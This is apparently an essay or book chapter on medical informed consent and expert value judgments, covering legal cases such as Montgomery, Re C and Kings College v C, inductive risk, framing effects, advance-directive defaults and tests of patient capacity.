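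The family's barrister, Robert Weir, argued that a doctor who calls a treatment clinically unsuitable is making a value judgment that the patient may not share. In McCulloch's case this was partly true. The experts disagreed about a fact, namely whether the drugs reduce the fluid. As long as nobody knew, somebody also had to decide whether a possible benefit to the heart was worth a possible upset stomach, and McCulloch could have had an opinion about that. (It may not have saved him. The Scottish appeal court saw no basis for concluding that he would have lived if he had taken the drugs.)

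The rule looks more worrying when applied to Montgomery. The UK Supreme Court noted that no responsible body of doctors had denied that a caesarean was a reasonable alternative for her. Suppose a responsible body had denied it, because its members shared McLellan's view of women's interests. Montgomery would still have had a right to hear about the risk of shoulder dystocia, but apparently not about the operation that would have avoided it. The court could reply that judges may reject a medical opinion that doesn't stand up to logical analysis, but a doctor isn't being illogical if she cares more about avoiding surgery than her patient does.

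### How much evidence is enough

Even a patient who gets the full list relies on experts to decide whether the evidence for each item is good enough. Philosophers of science argue that this decision involves values too. They call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

Richard Rudner gave the classic version in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

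The arithmetic is the same as for doctors who override their patients. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a scientist should accept it only when its probability is above 99 percent. She can learn from the evidence how probable the hypothesis is, but not how much worse one mistake is than the other.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let the people affected decide what to do. This reply is attractive, and close to what *Montgomery* requires of doctors. Rudner had anticipated it and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80 percent. Jeffrey could fairly answer that people can be 80 percent confident of something without accepting a hypothesis about their confidence.

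Heather Douglas has a better answer to Jeffrey. In "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), she points out that scientists make choices of this kind long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who calls borderline slides cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous than one who calls them harmless, and any probability calculated from the counts will reflect that choice.

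McLellan faced a similar choice. She would have offered Montgomery a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. From the last scan, she estimated that it would weigh 3.9 kilograms at 38 weeks. But she had planned the delivery for five days after that, and she later accepted that an estimate for the planned day would have been over 4 kilograms. Ultrasound estimates can also be wrong by 10 percent in either direction, so a baby estimated at 3.9 kilograms could weigh anywhere from about 3.5 to 4.3. She ignored this margin because taking it into account would have meant "sectioning virtually all diabetics". The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms at birth.

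By treating an estimate of 3.9 kilograms as safely below the limit, McLellan was assuming that unnecessary caesareans were a worse mistake than missed large babies, though a patient who heard the figure would take it for a plain fact. By McLellan's own account, most of her patients would have thought the opposite about which mistake was worse. Douglas allows scientists to consider the consequences of error when they decide how much evidence they need, so McLellan wasn't wrong to consider them, but she was wrong to use her own view of them for a decision that belonged to the patient.

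Courts have left another of these decisions to doctors. In a case from 2018 that the UK Supreme Court relied on, a Mrs Duce had been left in serious, permanent pain by a hysterectomy in 2008. Her doctors had warned her about ordinary pain after surgery, but not about chronic pain. The Court of Appeal held that they had no duty to, because gynaecologists at the time did not understand the risk well enough. It would be unfair to blame doctors for failing to mention something they had no reason to suspect. Between having no suspicion and having established a risk, though, there is a long stretch in which some patients would want to know and others would not. (Duce would have lost anyway, since the judge found that she would have gone ahead with the operation.)

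This weakens the idea of handing every factual question to doctors more than it weakens Veatch's position. If doctors can't finish their own part without making value judgments, their training qualifies them for less of the decision than it first seemed. Doctors and patients can partly remedy this in the consulting room. McLellan could have told Montgomery that the baby would probably weigh about 3.9 kilograms and might well weigh over 4. The patient can ask what happens if the estimate is wrong and which treatments the doctor has left out.

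### Aims for citizens, means for experts

The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a similar division of labour for democracies. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he argues that citizens should choose the aims of their society and the trade-offs between them, while politicians, officials and experts should work out how to achieve those aims. Voters wouldn't need to understand how interest rates affect employment, and economists would get no special say over how much unemployment is tolerable. In "Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens" (2012), Christiano adds that expert opinion should act as a filter, so that politicians don't base policy on theories outside the range of views experts defend.

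This filter has the same weakness as the doctor's list. An economist who says that rent control isn't a serious option may mean that it won't keep rents down, which is a claim about means. Or she may mean that security for existing tenants isn't worth having fewer new flats, which is a claim about how to trade one aim against another. A voter who hears only her verdict can't tell which she means. Christiano's filter is at least more generous than the rule in *McCulloch*, because it lets through theories that a serious minority of experts support, whereas *McCulloch* allows a doctor to leave out a treatment that she knows other responsible doctors would offer.

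People also care about means for their own sake. A government could reduce road deaths by lowering speed limits or by tracking every car. Someone who voted for fewer road deaths hasn't said which she would prefer. Christiano can count privacy among the aims, but then citizens would have to rank their aims in enough detail to settle thousands of choices like this one, and elections don't produce such detailed rankings.

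His proposal does somewhat better on inductive risk, because a public can choose some standards of proof for itself. Criminal courts convict only when guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, which amounts to a public decision that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. A legislature could likewise decide how strong the evidence against a chemical must be before a regulator bans it, but it can't tell the pathologist what to do with each doubtful slide.

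The economist Robin Hanson would rely less on officially recognised experts. In "Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?" (2013), he describes a system called futarchy. Voters elect representatives who define a numerical measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on which policies would raise it. Each proposal has two markets in the future value of the measure. One cancels all its trades if the proposal is rejected, and the other cancels them if it is adopted. If, on a scale from 0 to 100, prices imply a value of 64 in the first market and 61 in the second, traders expect the proposal to raise welfare by 3 points, and it becomes law.

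Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can make money by correcting it, so voters don't have to identify the experts themselves, which was the problem Viehoff raised about political expertise. The menu is also more open, because non-experts can put forward proposals. But anything the welfare measure leaves out has no effect on prices. If the measure includes deaths and income but omits privacy, traders who expect car tracking to save lives without reducing income much will bid its price up, even if the public hates the idea. Whoever drafts the measure now makes the value judgments that a doctor makes when she draws up her list.

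Hanson's markets produce an expected value, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities, so nobody has to declare a hypothesis true. But inductive risk remains, because Hanson wants a proposal to pass only when the market *clearly* favours it, and someone must decide how large the gap between the prices has to be. Requiring a larger gap will block more good policies but let through fewer bad ones. Officials will also face borderline cases when they measure welfare to settle the bets.

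An average can also obscure what people care about most. If the measure were years of life, traders using the survival figures above would favour surgery for every lung-cancer patient, including the one who would rather be sure of the next two years. The drafters could give earlier years more weight, but they would have to use the same weights for everyone. If the two patients chose for themselves, each could have the treatment that suited them.

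More accurate advice would solve only part of this problem. Inductive risk shrinks as predictions approach certainty, because when the evidence makes a hypothesis 99.9 percent certain, it rarely matters whether the standard of proof is 90 or 95 percent. But advisers would still have to choose which options to present. An adviser who could foresee exactly what rent control would do to tenants and builders would still have to decide whether it was worth putting to the voters.

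## Withheld diagnoses and preset choices

A doctor who chooses which treatments to mention influences the patient's decision without overruling it. She can also do this by withholding the diagnosis or by handing the patient a form with one option already ticked. In both cases the patient can still refuse treatment, but how well that right protects them depends on whether they know what the doctor is doing.

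### Telling patients they have cancer

In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published a survey of 219 Chicago doctors, 90 percent of whom generally did not tell cancer patients their diagnosis. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* cites other American surveys with similar results. In 1953 only 31 percent of 442 Philadelphia doctors said they always told patients the details of the diagnosis, and in 1960 only 16 percent of 5,000 doctors said they always did.

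Doctors feared that patients could not cope with the news. In a 1950s radio series for doctors, which WNYC describes in *The Approach to the Cancer Patient and His Family*, the surgeon Harold Sage asked, "Is the truth a necessity?" He thought the answer depended on the patient's personality, education, age and faith. But in polls for the American Cancer Society in 1948, 1955 and 1962, between 60 and 64 percent of people said that a doctor who finds cancer should tell the patient.

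For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent Oken's questionnaire to 699 doctors on the staff of a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97 percent preferred to tell patients they had cancer. The response rate was low, and doctors who favoured telling may have been more likely to reply. But even if all 435 who didn't reply preferred not to tell, about 37 percent of the staff would have favoured telling, compared with at most 10 percent of Oken's doctors.

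By then, drugs could cure some cancers, such as Hodgkin's disease, so the diagnosis no longer always meant death, and it is hard to give someone months of chemotherapy without saying what it is for. Courts had also decided *Natanson* and *Canterbury*. CancerNetwork emphasises that doctors had assumed whatever was medically good for a patient was good for her, and came to think they had to ask about her own beliefs and goals. The two surveys can't show which of these changes mattered most.

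The reversal does not seem to have come from new evidence about how patients react to the truth. In both surveys, doctors said they based their policy mainly on clinical experience, though the two policies were opposites. Oken's doctors rarely told patients, so they can't have had much experience of doing so. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still relying on "emotion-laden personal conviction" rather than well-designed research. A patient in 1961 who deferred to the 90 percent would have been deferring to a value judgment and an untested prediction about how she would take the news.

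Doctors went on withholding the prognosis after they had begun to disclose the diagnosis. UChicago Medicine's *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients* (2001) describes a study in which doctors were willing to give their best estimate of how long the patient would live in only 37 percent of cases. In 40 percent, they would knowingly have given an inaccurate estimate. In *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a more recent survey from an Islamic cultural context, 99.3 percent of health workers thought patients should be told they had cancer. Only 6.7 percent thought patients should be told that the outlook was poor, compared with 36.3 percent of the patients themselves.

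Doctors can also be wrong about which patients want to know their diagnosis. In the survey reported in *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, fewer than 2 percent of patients would have wanted a cancer diagnosis kept from them or left to their family, but about 15 percent of the doctors believed their patients wanted this.

The easiest way to find out whether patients want to hear a diagnosis is to ask before the test results arrive. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) recommended asking whether they want the information themselves or would rather have their families handle it. In *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (2004), Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues surveyed voters in Tokyo and found that 70 percent of those who wanted a full and immediate diagnosis would still let the doctor decide when to tell them. A doctor who withholds news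 from a patient who has agreed to this isn't deceiving her.

### Therapeutic privilege

The law still gives doctors a limited permission, called therapeutic privilege, to withhold information whose disclosure would seriously harm the patient. In *Canterbury*, Judge Robinson described patients who become so ill or distraught on hearing of a risk that they can't make a rational decision, or that their reaction interferes with treatment. The doctor needs sound medical grounds for expecting this of the particular patient, and must produce evidence of those grounds if the patient sues. Even then, Robinson thought, the doctor might have to tell a close relative instead.

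Robinson warned that without tight limits the privilege could "devour the disclosure rule itself". He therefore held that doctors may not stay silent to stop a patient from refusing treatment they think the patient needs. Kerr and Reed set the same limit in *Montgomery*. This limit rules out McLellan's reason for staying silent, which was that women who knew the risk would ask for a caesarean.

Without that limit, a doctor could withhold any material risk simply because it might change the patient's decision, and would have to disclose only facts that wouldn't affect it.

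Courts have seldom upheld the privilege. In *Nishi v. Hartwell* (1970), the Supreme Court of Hawaii excused doctors who had not told a frightened man with heart disease that an X-ray examination of his aorta might paralyse him. The examination did paralyse him. In *Battersby v Tottman* (1985), a South Australian court excused a doctor who had not warned a severely depressed and suicidal woman that a high dose of her medicine could damage her eyes. The doctor thought she was too ill to weigh the warning and would refuse the drug. In 1991 an Ontario judge declined to recognise the privilege at all.

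*Battersby* shows how little room there is for the privilege. If the woman could not weigh the risk to her eyes, she lacked capacity, and the doctor could have treated her in her best interests without relying on the privilege. If she could weigh it, the chance that she might refuse did not justify withholding it. The privilege is needed only for the few competent patients whom the news itself would seriously harm.

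### When the warning causes the symptom

Nocebo effects, symptoms that people get because they expect them, are a harder case because they happen to ordinary, competent patients. Mondaini and colleagues (2007) gave finasteride to men with enlarged prostates and told only half of them that it might cause sexual problems. A year later, 44 percent of the men who had heard the warning reported at least one such problem, compared with 15 percent of the others. Part of the gap may come from warned men noticing or mentioning problems they would otherwise have ignored. But if most of the gap is real, warning 100 men gives more than 25 of them a problem they would not have had.

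Consent forms can have the same effect. Myers, Cairns and Singer (1987) looked at a trial of two drugs for heart patients in which two of the three centres listed stomach upsets as a possible side effect on the consent form. Six times as many patients dropped out because of minor stomach complaints at those centres as at the third. Ulcers and bleeding, which a doctor can verify, were about equally common with either form.

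Therapeutic privilege is a poor justification for withholding a drug's side effects, even when the doctor is trying to prevent a symptom and not a refusal. An upset stomach isn't serious harm. Sexual problems are more serious, but that is why many men would want to hear about them before agreeing to take the drug. A man who develops them also needs to know that the drug may be responsible, or he won't know that stopping it might help.

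To limit the damage, a doctor can also explain that people who hear a list of minor side effects are more likely to get them, and let the patient choose whether to hear it. Telling patients about this nocebo effect can persuade them to take a useful drug. Wood and colleagues (2020) studied 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects. Each spent four months on a statin, four on a placebo and four on neither, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 100, their symptoms averaged 16.3 on the statin, 15.4 on the placebo and 8.0 on neither. After the researchers showed the patients their own results, half went back on statins.

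### Ninety survivors or ten deaths

Even a doctor who discloses everything has to choose how to word it. The lung-cancer survival figures in the comparison of surgery with radiation came from an experiment on how wording affects patients' choices, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). McNeil and her colleagues asked 238 patients with other illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose a treatment. Some read how many people out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others how many would be dead.

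*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18 percent of people chose radiation over surgery when the figures counted survivors, and 44 percent did when the figures counted deaths. The usual explanation is that cutting the risk of dying in surgery from 10 percent to zero sounds like a bigger gain than raising the chance of surviving it from 90 to 100 percent. Experienced doctors were just as susceptible as patients, so a doctor can't assume her own preference is unbiased.

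If about a quarter of people would rank the outcomes differently when the doctor changes her wording, it is unclear which ranking she should respect. This complicates the idea that doctors supply facts and patients rank the outcomes.

But many of them may have misread the numbers. In the version about deaths, 10 people die during surgery or soon after it, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of the fifth. Each figure includes the ones before it, but some readers add them up and get 108 deaths among 100 patients. The same mistake gives 101 deaths for radiation, which makes it look safer in the long run, although the true totals are 66 deaths for surgery and 78 for radiation.

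Macchi and Zulato tested this explanation in *Numbers do not add up!* (2021). With the original wording, 64 percent of their students chose surgery when they read about survivors and 22 percent when they read about deaths. When the researchers listed only the *additional* deaths in each period, the figures were 73 and 71 percent, and the framing effect disappeared. In a further experiment, 430 people all read about deaths. About half of those given the original wording thought the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11 percent of those who saw the deaths listed separately.

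Macchi and Zulato accept that misreading is only one possible explanation, and earlier experiments with separate figures for each period had mixed results. Still, their finding is encouraging for informed consent because it suggests that many people in the original experiment had stable preferences but got bad information.

Macchi and Zulato's finding also counts against an old argument for telling patients less. Lipkin argued in *On Telling Patients the Truth* that doctors often can't convey accurate information, because patients know little about how the body works and hear selectively when anxious. Some of that is surely true. But Macchi and Zulato's readers misunderstood a badly written sentence, and most understood a better one. A doctor should try explaining the facts differently before she decides that her patients can't follow them.

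### A box already ticked

An advance directive is a set of instructions a person gives, while she has capacity, for her treatment if she loses it. In *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues tested how easily the form itself affects those instructions. They randomly assigned 132 patients aged 50 or over with incurable chest diseases, mostly lung cancer and chronic lung disease, to one of three forms. One form had care aimed at comfort already marked, another had care aimed at prolonging life marked, and the third had nothing marked. All three were real, legally valid forms with the same options, and patients could change a preset choice by crossing it out and initialling another.

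Halpern, Small and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days*, repeated the experiment with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics. Among the patients who returned a valid form, these shares chose comfort care:

| Option already marked | 2013 trial | 2020 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% | 63.5% |
| None | 61% | 49.5% |
| Prolonging life | 43% | 37.5% |

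The preset cross also affected patients' choices about specific treatments. In the 2013 trial, 54 percent of patients whose form was preset to comfort care declined a feeding tube, compared with 26 percent of those whose form was preset to life-prolonging care.

These figures exclude patients who never returned the form, who made up more than a quarter of the first trial and nearly half of the second. Counting them as not having chosen comfort shrinks the gap between the two preset forms from 34 points to 19 in the first trial and from 26 to 12 in the second, which is still a large effect for marking a choice in advance.

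The preset forms had no visible effect on patients' care. The 2020 trial followed patients for a median of 18 months and found no differences in quality of life, place of death, hospital admissions or the cost of hospital care. Patients with either preset form spent at least as many days alive and out of hospital as those with the blank one. This may be because an advance directive matters only if the patient loses capacity and somebody consults it. The trial, whose main aim was to rule out harm, could also have missed small effects. Nobody has yet shown that a well-chosen default gives dying patients better care.

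In the 2013 trial, the researchers phoned the patients who had returned forms, explained the three versions, read each patient's choices back and asked whether she wanted to change anything. Only two of the 95 reconsidered, and neither changed a decision about care. Patients in all three groups were about equally satisfied with their planning. Halpern and colleagues concluded that many seriously ill people have no deep-seated preferences about these choices.

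They may be right, but the phone call was a weak test. By then each patient had a completed form, which Pennsylvania law required two witnesses or a notary to sign, and changing it meant filling in another. The researchers were therefore checking the effect of the original default after a new one, keeping the signed form, was already in place.

### Can you refuse a nudge?

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people's choices without removing any option or making it much costlier. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges in *Nudge* (2008). Their best-known example is a cafeteria, where the food has to go in some order and people take more of whatever comes first. Since the manager can't avoid influencing them, she may as well put the fruit first, and anyone who wants cake can still take it.

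The first half of this defence, that some default is unavoidable, is stronger for advance directives than it may seem. Even a form with no preselected choice isn't neutral, because if a patient leaves it blank, relatives and doctors will decide for her, and hospitals tend to prolong life unless someone tells them not to. Someone has to decide what happens to patients who express no wish, but the form doesn't have to come with a box already ticked, as the third form in Halpern's trials shows.

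The fact that some default is unavoidable doesn't settle which one to choose. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off *as judged by themselves*. But if Halpern's patients were equally content with whichever form they got, their own judgment doesn't favour either. Somebody else then has to choose, and it matters who, because a hospital that saves money when patients decline intensive care has its own reason to prefer the comfort form.

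The other half of the defence, that people can easily opt out, holds for someone who has noticed the steering. Ms B knew that her ventilator was on and could say that she wanted it off. A patient who takes a preset cross for a neutral feature of the form sees nothing to object to. She still has the right to choose differently, but she doesn't know that anyone is trying to influence her choice. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) argue that such steering reduces people's control over their own choices even when it leaves every option open.

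One remedy is to ask whether a method would still work if the people it affects knew about it. Thaler and Sunstein accept a similar principle, taken from John Rawls, that forbids a government to use methods it could not defend in public. Withholding a cancer diagnosis fails this test, because a patient who knows what is being withheld knows the diagnosis. Telling a patient only how many people died would probably lose much of its effect if she also saw how many survived. Defaults do surprisingly well. In "Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged" (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues told people about the default in a hypothetical advance directive, some of them before they filled it in, and the default still influenced their choices.

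A method can pass this test and still be unjustified. Tying a patient to the bed, for example, works even when she knows about it. A disclosed default may also work for a bad reason, such as patients being tired or taking the preset cross as medical advice. If the hospital means it as advice, it would do better to say so and give its reasons, so that patients can question them.

Concealment that fails the test can still be acceptable if the person agrees to it. In a drug trial, volunteers don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, and the trial would be much less useful if they did. But they know that the researchers are hiding this from them, and why, and they can leave. So a doctor who wants to conceal something should also ask whether she could tell the patient *that* she is concealing it and get the patient's agreement. Oken's doctors could have asked patients before the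 biopsy whether they wanted to hear bad news, but few seem to have thought they needed to.

### Forecasts kept from the public

Governments sometimes withhold bad forecasts, or play them down, because they fear panic. Like Oken's doctors, they are often acting on a prediction they have seldom tested, and a government that always keeps quiet never finds out whether the prediction is right. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli and others who studied disasters found that panic is rare, and that people mostly help each other and try to find out what is happening.

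False reassurance can also lead people to skip a precaution they would otherwise have taken. In March 2009, after months of small tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a senior civil protection official told a television interviewer that there was no danger. He had no forecast to hide, because nobody could predict an earthquake or rule one out. Some residents who would normally have gone outside after a tremor stayed indoors. An earthquake on 6 April killed more than 300 people, and the official was later convicted of manslaughter.

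The limit on therapeutic privilege helps distinguish between reasons for withholding public information. Suppose a health ministry expects hospitals to run out of beds in three weeks. It might delay the announcement by a day so that pharmacies can stock up before people rush to them, which would be an attempt to prevent harm caused by the news itself. But if it keeps quiet because it wants people to keep shopping and the news would make them stay at home, it is doing what McLellan did, hiding a fact because of the choices people would make if they knew it.

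Bank runs are the closest thing in public life to a nocebo effect. If a government announces that a bank may fail, depositors will withdraw their money, which may cause the failure. The case for silence is stronger than in medicine because depositors who rush to withdraw can ruin those who don't, so silence protects people from each other's decisions as well as their own.

The United States deals with part of this problem openly. Banks that borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending window might face a run if their names were published immediately, so the law requires the Federal Reserve to publish them about two years later. Depositors don't know which banks are borrowing today, but they can know that the Federal Reserve is withholding the names and for how long. They can also vote for politicians who would change the rule. Their position is close to that of volunteers in a drug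 trial, except that a depositor who dislikes the rule can't opt out of it alone.

A secret decision to hide a forecast has none of these safeguards, and the government has a motive that doctors usually lack, because voters use forecasts to judge its performance. A finance minister who suppresses a prediction of recession a month before an election may sincerely fear for the markets, but she is also withholding evidence from voters who are about to decide whether to keep her, so the decision should not be hers. An independent forecasting office could publish every forecast on a fixed date, and any exception could require the agreement of a committee that includes the opposition.

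## C's gangrenous foot and tests of competence

A patient has the right to refuse treatment only if she has capacity, so whoever assesses her capacity can take that right away. The English legal test for capacity comes from the case of C, a man who believed he was a great doctor.

C, as the courts call him, went to prison in the early 1960s for stabbing a woman he had lived with. Doctors there found that he had paranoid schizophrenia, and he was transferred to Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, where he spent about thirty years. According to Wheeler's *Capacity* (2023), his delusions included an international medical career in which he had never lost a patient. In September 1993, when C was 68, his foot became gangrenous. A surgeon thought he would soon die unless his leg was amputated below the knee, and put his chance of surviving without the operation at 15 percent at best.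 C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one".

The surgeon booked the operation hoping that C would change his mind, but would not go ahead without his clear consent. C agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. The hospital still refused to promise that it would never amputate, so C asked the High Court for an injunction.

The experts disagreed. The surgeon had met many patients who refused to lose a limb, and he didn't find C unusual. C's own psychiatrist was sure he could not make the decision. *The Right to Choose* (1994) recounts why the judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, discounted her opinion. Nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the risk, and Thorpe thought her belief that C was about to die had influenced her view of his ability to decide. An outside psychiatrist testified that C could take in and remember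 the facts but did not really believe them and could not evaluate them. Even so, this psychiatrist thought C's impairment too slight to outweigh his autonomy.

Thorpe judged C's competence more favourably than this expert did. He found that C had understood the information, believed it "in his own way" and reached a clear choice. In *Re C*, decided in October 1993 and reported in 1994, he forbade the hospital to amputate, then or in the future, without C's written consent.

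The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no* reports that C left Broadmoor for a hostel and kept both legs until he died. Wheeler has reason to believe that C lived at least another ten years and died of heart disease. C's survival doesn't show that the surgeon was wrong, because the surgeon had given him some chance of surviving, the amputation itself carried a 15 percent risk of death, and surgery saved C in the end. Thorpe's ruling would have been just as sound if C had died that winter, because it was about how C had made his decision, not its outcome.

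### From *Re C* to the Mental Capacity Act

Thorpe divided a decision into three stages, which The Independent's *Law Report* (1993) lists as taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to arrive at a choice. Parliament adapted this test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales. Under the Act, a person cannot make a decision for himself if he is unable to do any one of four things:

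1. understand the relevant information, including the likely consequences of deciding either way
2. retain it for long enough to decide
3. use or weigh it
4. communicate the decision by any means

He lacks capacity only if this inability comes from an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain. The list no longer includes belief, though it is hard to see how anyone could use information he flatly disbelieves.

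The Act presumes that every adult has capacity, so anyone who claims that a person lacks it must show that this is more likely than not. Nobody may find a person incapable before taking all practicable steps to help him decide, or merely because his decision is unwise. Capacity is also specific to a particular decision at a particular time. A man who can't manage his savings may still be able to refuse an operation, and someone who is confused on Monday may be capable by Thursday.

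When a patient is found to lack capacity, someone else makes the decision, but that person may still side with the patient. In the Court of Protection case *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), a mentally ill man of 73 with a severely infected foot lacked the capacity to decide about amputation, so the judge had to decide what was in his best interests. The judge ruled against amputation, largely because Mr B fiercely opposed it. In a later case, The Independent reported, another judge found that a man with gangrene lacked capacity and allowed surgeons to remove part of his leg, using restraint if necessary.

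### How many patients can decide

Courts see only the disputed cases. To find out how common incapacity is, Grisso and Appelbaum tested three groups of American hospital patients in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (1995): 75 with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They compared these patients with 249 people from the same communities who had none of these illnesses, matched for age, sex, race and social background.

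The researchers measured four abilities that American courts look for. To test *understanding*, a researcher described an illness and its treatments and asked the participant to explain them back. *Appreciation* meant acknowledging one's own documented symptoms and accepting that treatment might help. For *reasoning*, participants recommended a treatment for an imaginary patient, explained their choice, and worked through some probability problems. The fourth ability was simply *expressing a choice*.

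The table shows the percentage who performed adequately on each of the three main measures, and on all of them together.

| Group | Understanding | Reasoning | Appreciation | All measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 72 | 76 | 77 | 48 |
| Depression | 95 | 92 | 88 | 76 |
| Heart disease | 93 | 100 | 98 | 88 |
| Community | 98 | 98 | not tested | 96 |

The published figures for heart disease are slightly inconsistent, since the failures on the separate measures add up to less than 10 percent. Few people in any group were unable to express a choice, including under 3 percent of the patients with schizophrenia and 12 percent of their healthy counterparts.

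About half of these patients with schizophrenia scored as "adequate" on every test, even though most took the tests within days of entering hospital. The true share is probably lower, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study. Grisso and Appelbaum also defined "adequate" statistically, setting the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning so that fewer than 5 percent of any community group would fall below them. They warn that a low score is not a finding of legal incompetence.

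A low score need not be permanent. Patients with schizophrenia averaged 4.7 out of 10 for understanding when they heard all the information at once, and 6.2 when they heard it again one paragraph at a time, about what their healthy counterparts had scored on first hearing. This supports the rule in the English Act that a person must get help before anyone declares her incapable.

Different measures also identify different patients as incompetent. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, a paper from the same project, reports that the legal standards do not form a scale from lenient to strict. A patient could fail on appreciation and pass on reasoning, or the reverse. A state that changes its standard therefore changes which patients lose the right to decide, and more patients lose it if the state requires several abilities at once.

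Doctors mostly question a patient's capacity when the patient refuses their advice. Grisso and Appelbaum cite research in which about 7 percent of psychiatric inpatients refused treatment, far less than the share of their own patients with schizophrenia who had serious difficulty deciding. Most impaired patients therefore accept treatment, usually without anyone checking whether they understood what they agreed to.

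### The sliding scale

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think it is right to examine refusals more closely. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), they argue that a test of competence has to balance the patient's well-being against her interest in deciding for herself. The more harm her choice seems likely to do her, compared with the alternatives, the better she must be at deciding before others have to accept it.

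Buchanan and Brock give three examples. A patient who agrees to a spinal tap for suspected meningitis needs very little competence, because the test is plainly in her interests. One who chooses between reasonable treatments for breast cancer needs a moderate amount, and one who refuses a simple operation for appendicitis needs the most. Lord Donaldson's rule in *Re T*, that a more serious refusal requires more capacity, is similar, but he looked at how much was at stake, while Buchanan and Brock also look at whether the choice is a good one.

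On their view, a patient may be competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it. There is a reasonable argument for this, though it sounds odd. If a patient with doubtful capacity accepts treatment that is clearly good for her, a mistake about her capacity matters little, because whoever decided in her place would probably have accepted it too. If she refuses and the doctors wrongly think her capable, she may die of appendicitis because of a choice she was not competent to make.

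Critics such as the philosopher Mark Wicclair reply that this lets assessors punish disagreement. The patient who accepts the appendix operation on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday may have understood it equally well on both days, yet be judged incompetent on Tuesday because she disagrees with her doctor. In the King's College case below, MacDonald quotes an English judge's warning against letting "the tail of welfare" wag "the dog of capacity".

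The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress favour a more modest way to take the stakes into account. The required level of ability stays the same, but doctors look for better *evidence* of it when a mistake would be serious. A nurse may take a patient's word that she doesn't want a sleeping pill. If the same patient refuses a life-saving operation, a doctor should sit down with her, explain the operation again and perhaps ask a colleague to see her.

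When a doctor decides whether a patient has capacity, the English Act sets the same standard of proof however much is at stake. A 45 percent chance that the patient lacks capacity is too low to override even a fatal refusal, while 55 percent is enough even if the decision is trivial. This is hard to reconcile with Lord Donaldson's advice to resolve doubt in favour of preserving life. The stakes can still matter, because a decision with grave consequences may give the patient more to understand.

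### A life that sparkles

The dispute over the sliding scale mattered in practice in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (MacDonald, 2015), when a London hospital asked the Court of Protection for permission to give a woman dialysis against her will. The court called her C too, so this report calls her Ms C.

Ms C had been married four times and cared mainly about her looks, men, money and what she called her "sparkly" life. She was diagnosed with breast cancer at 49, and the following summer she lost her partner, her business and her home. In September 2015 she took an overdose of paracetamol with champagne. She survived, but her liver was damaged and her kidneys failed, so she needed dialysis three times a week. One consultant thought her kidneys had an 85 to 95 percent chance of recovering, though the odds would fall as the weeks passed. Without dialysis she would probably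 die within ten days. She accepted dialysis for several weeks and then refused any more.

Two psychiatrists concluded that she could not use or weigh her prognosis. Dr R pointed to her "black and white" thinking and her refusal to imagine recovering. Professor P added that she showed no ability to see things from her daughters' point of view or to weigh what her death would do to them. A third psychiatrist thought she had capacity, but he did not explain in his report how he had reached this view.

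MacDonald ruled that the hospital had not proved its case. The medical notes showed that her doctors had often been less hopeful with her than they were in court. The day before one of her refusals, a doctor had told her that nobody could predict how long her recovery would take or how complete it would be. On other occasions she had accepted that she might recover, and said she did not want to. MacDonald held that a person who considers a fact and gives it no weight has still weighed it, and that the law doesn't set how much weight a patient must give a good prognosis.

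Buchanan and Brock's scale would probably have reversed the result. Most people would consider Ms C's refusal far worse for her than dialysis, so she would have needed the highest level of competence. Dr R seems to have applied a similar standard. He was looking for "a balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position", and MacDonald suspected that this set the test too high. MacDonald also called the case finely balanced, so Ms C would probably have failed a stricter test.

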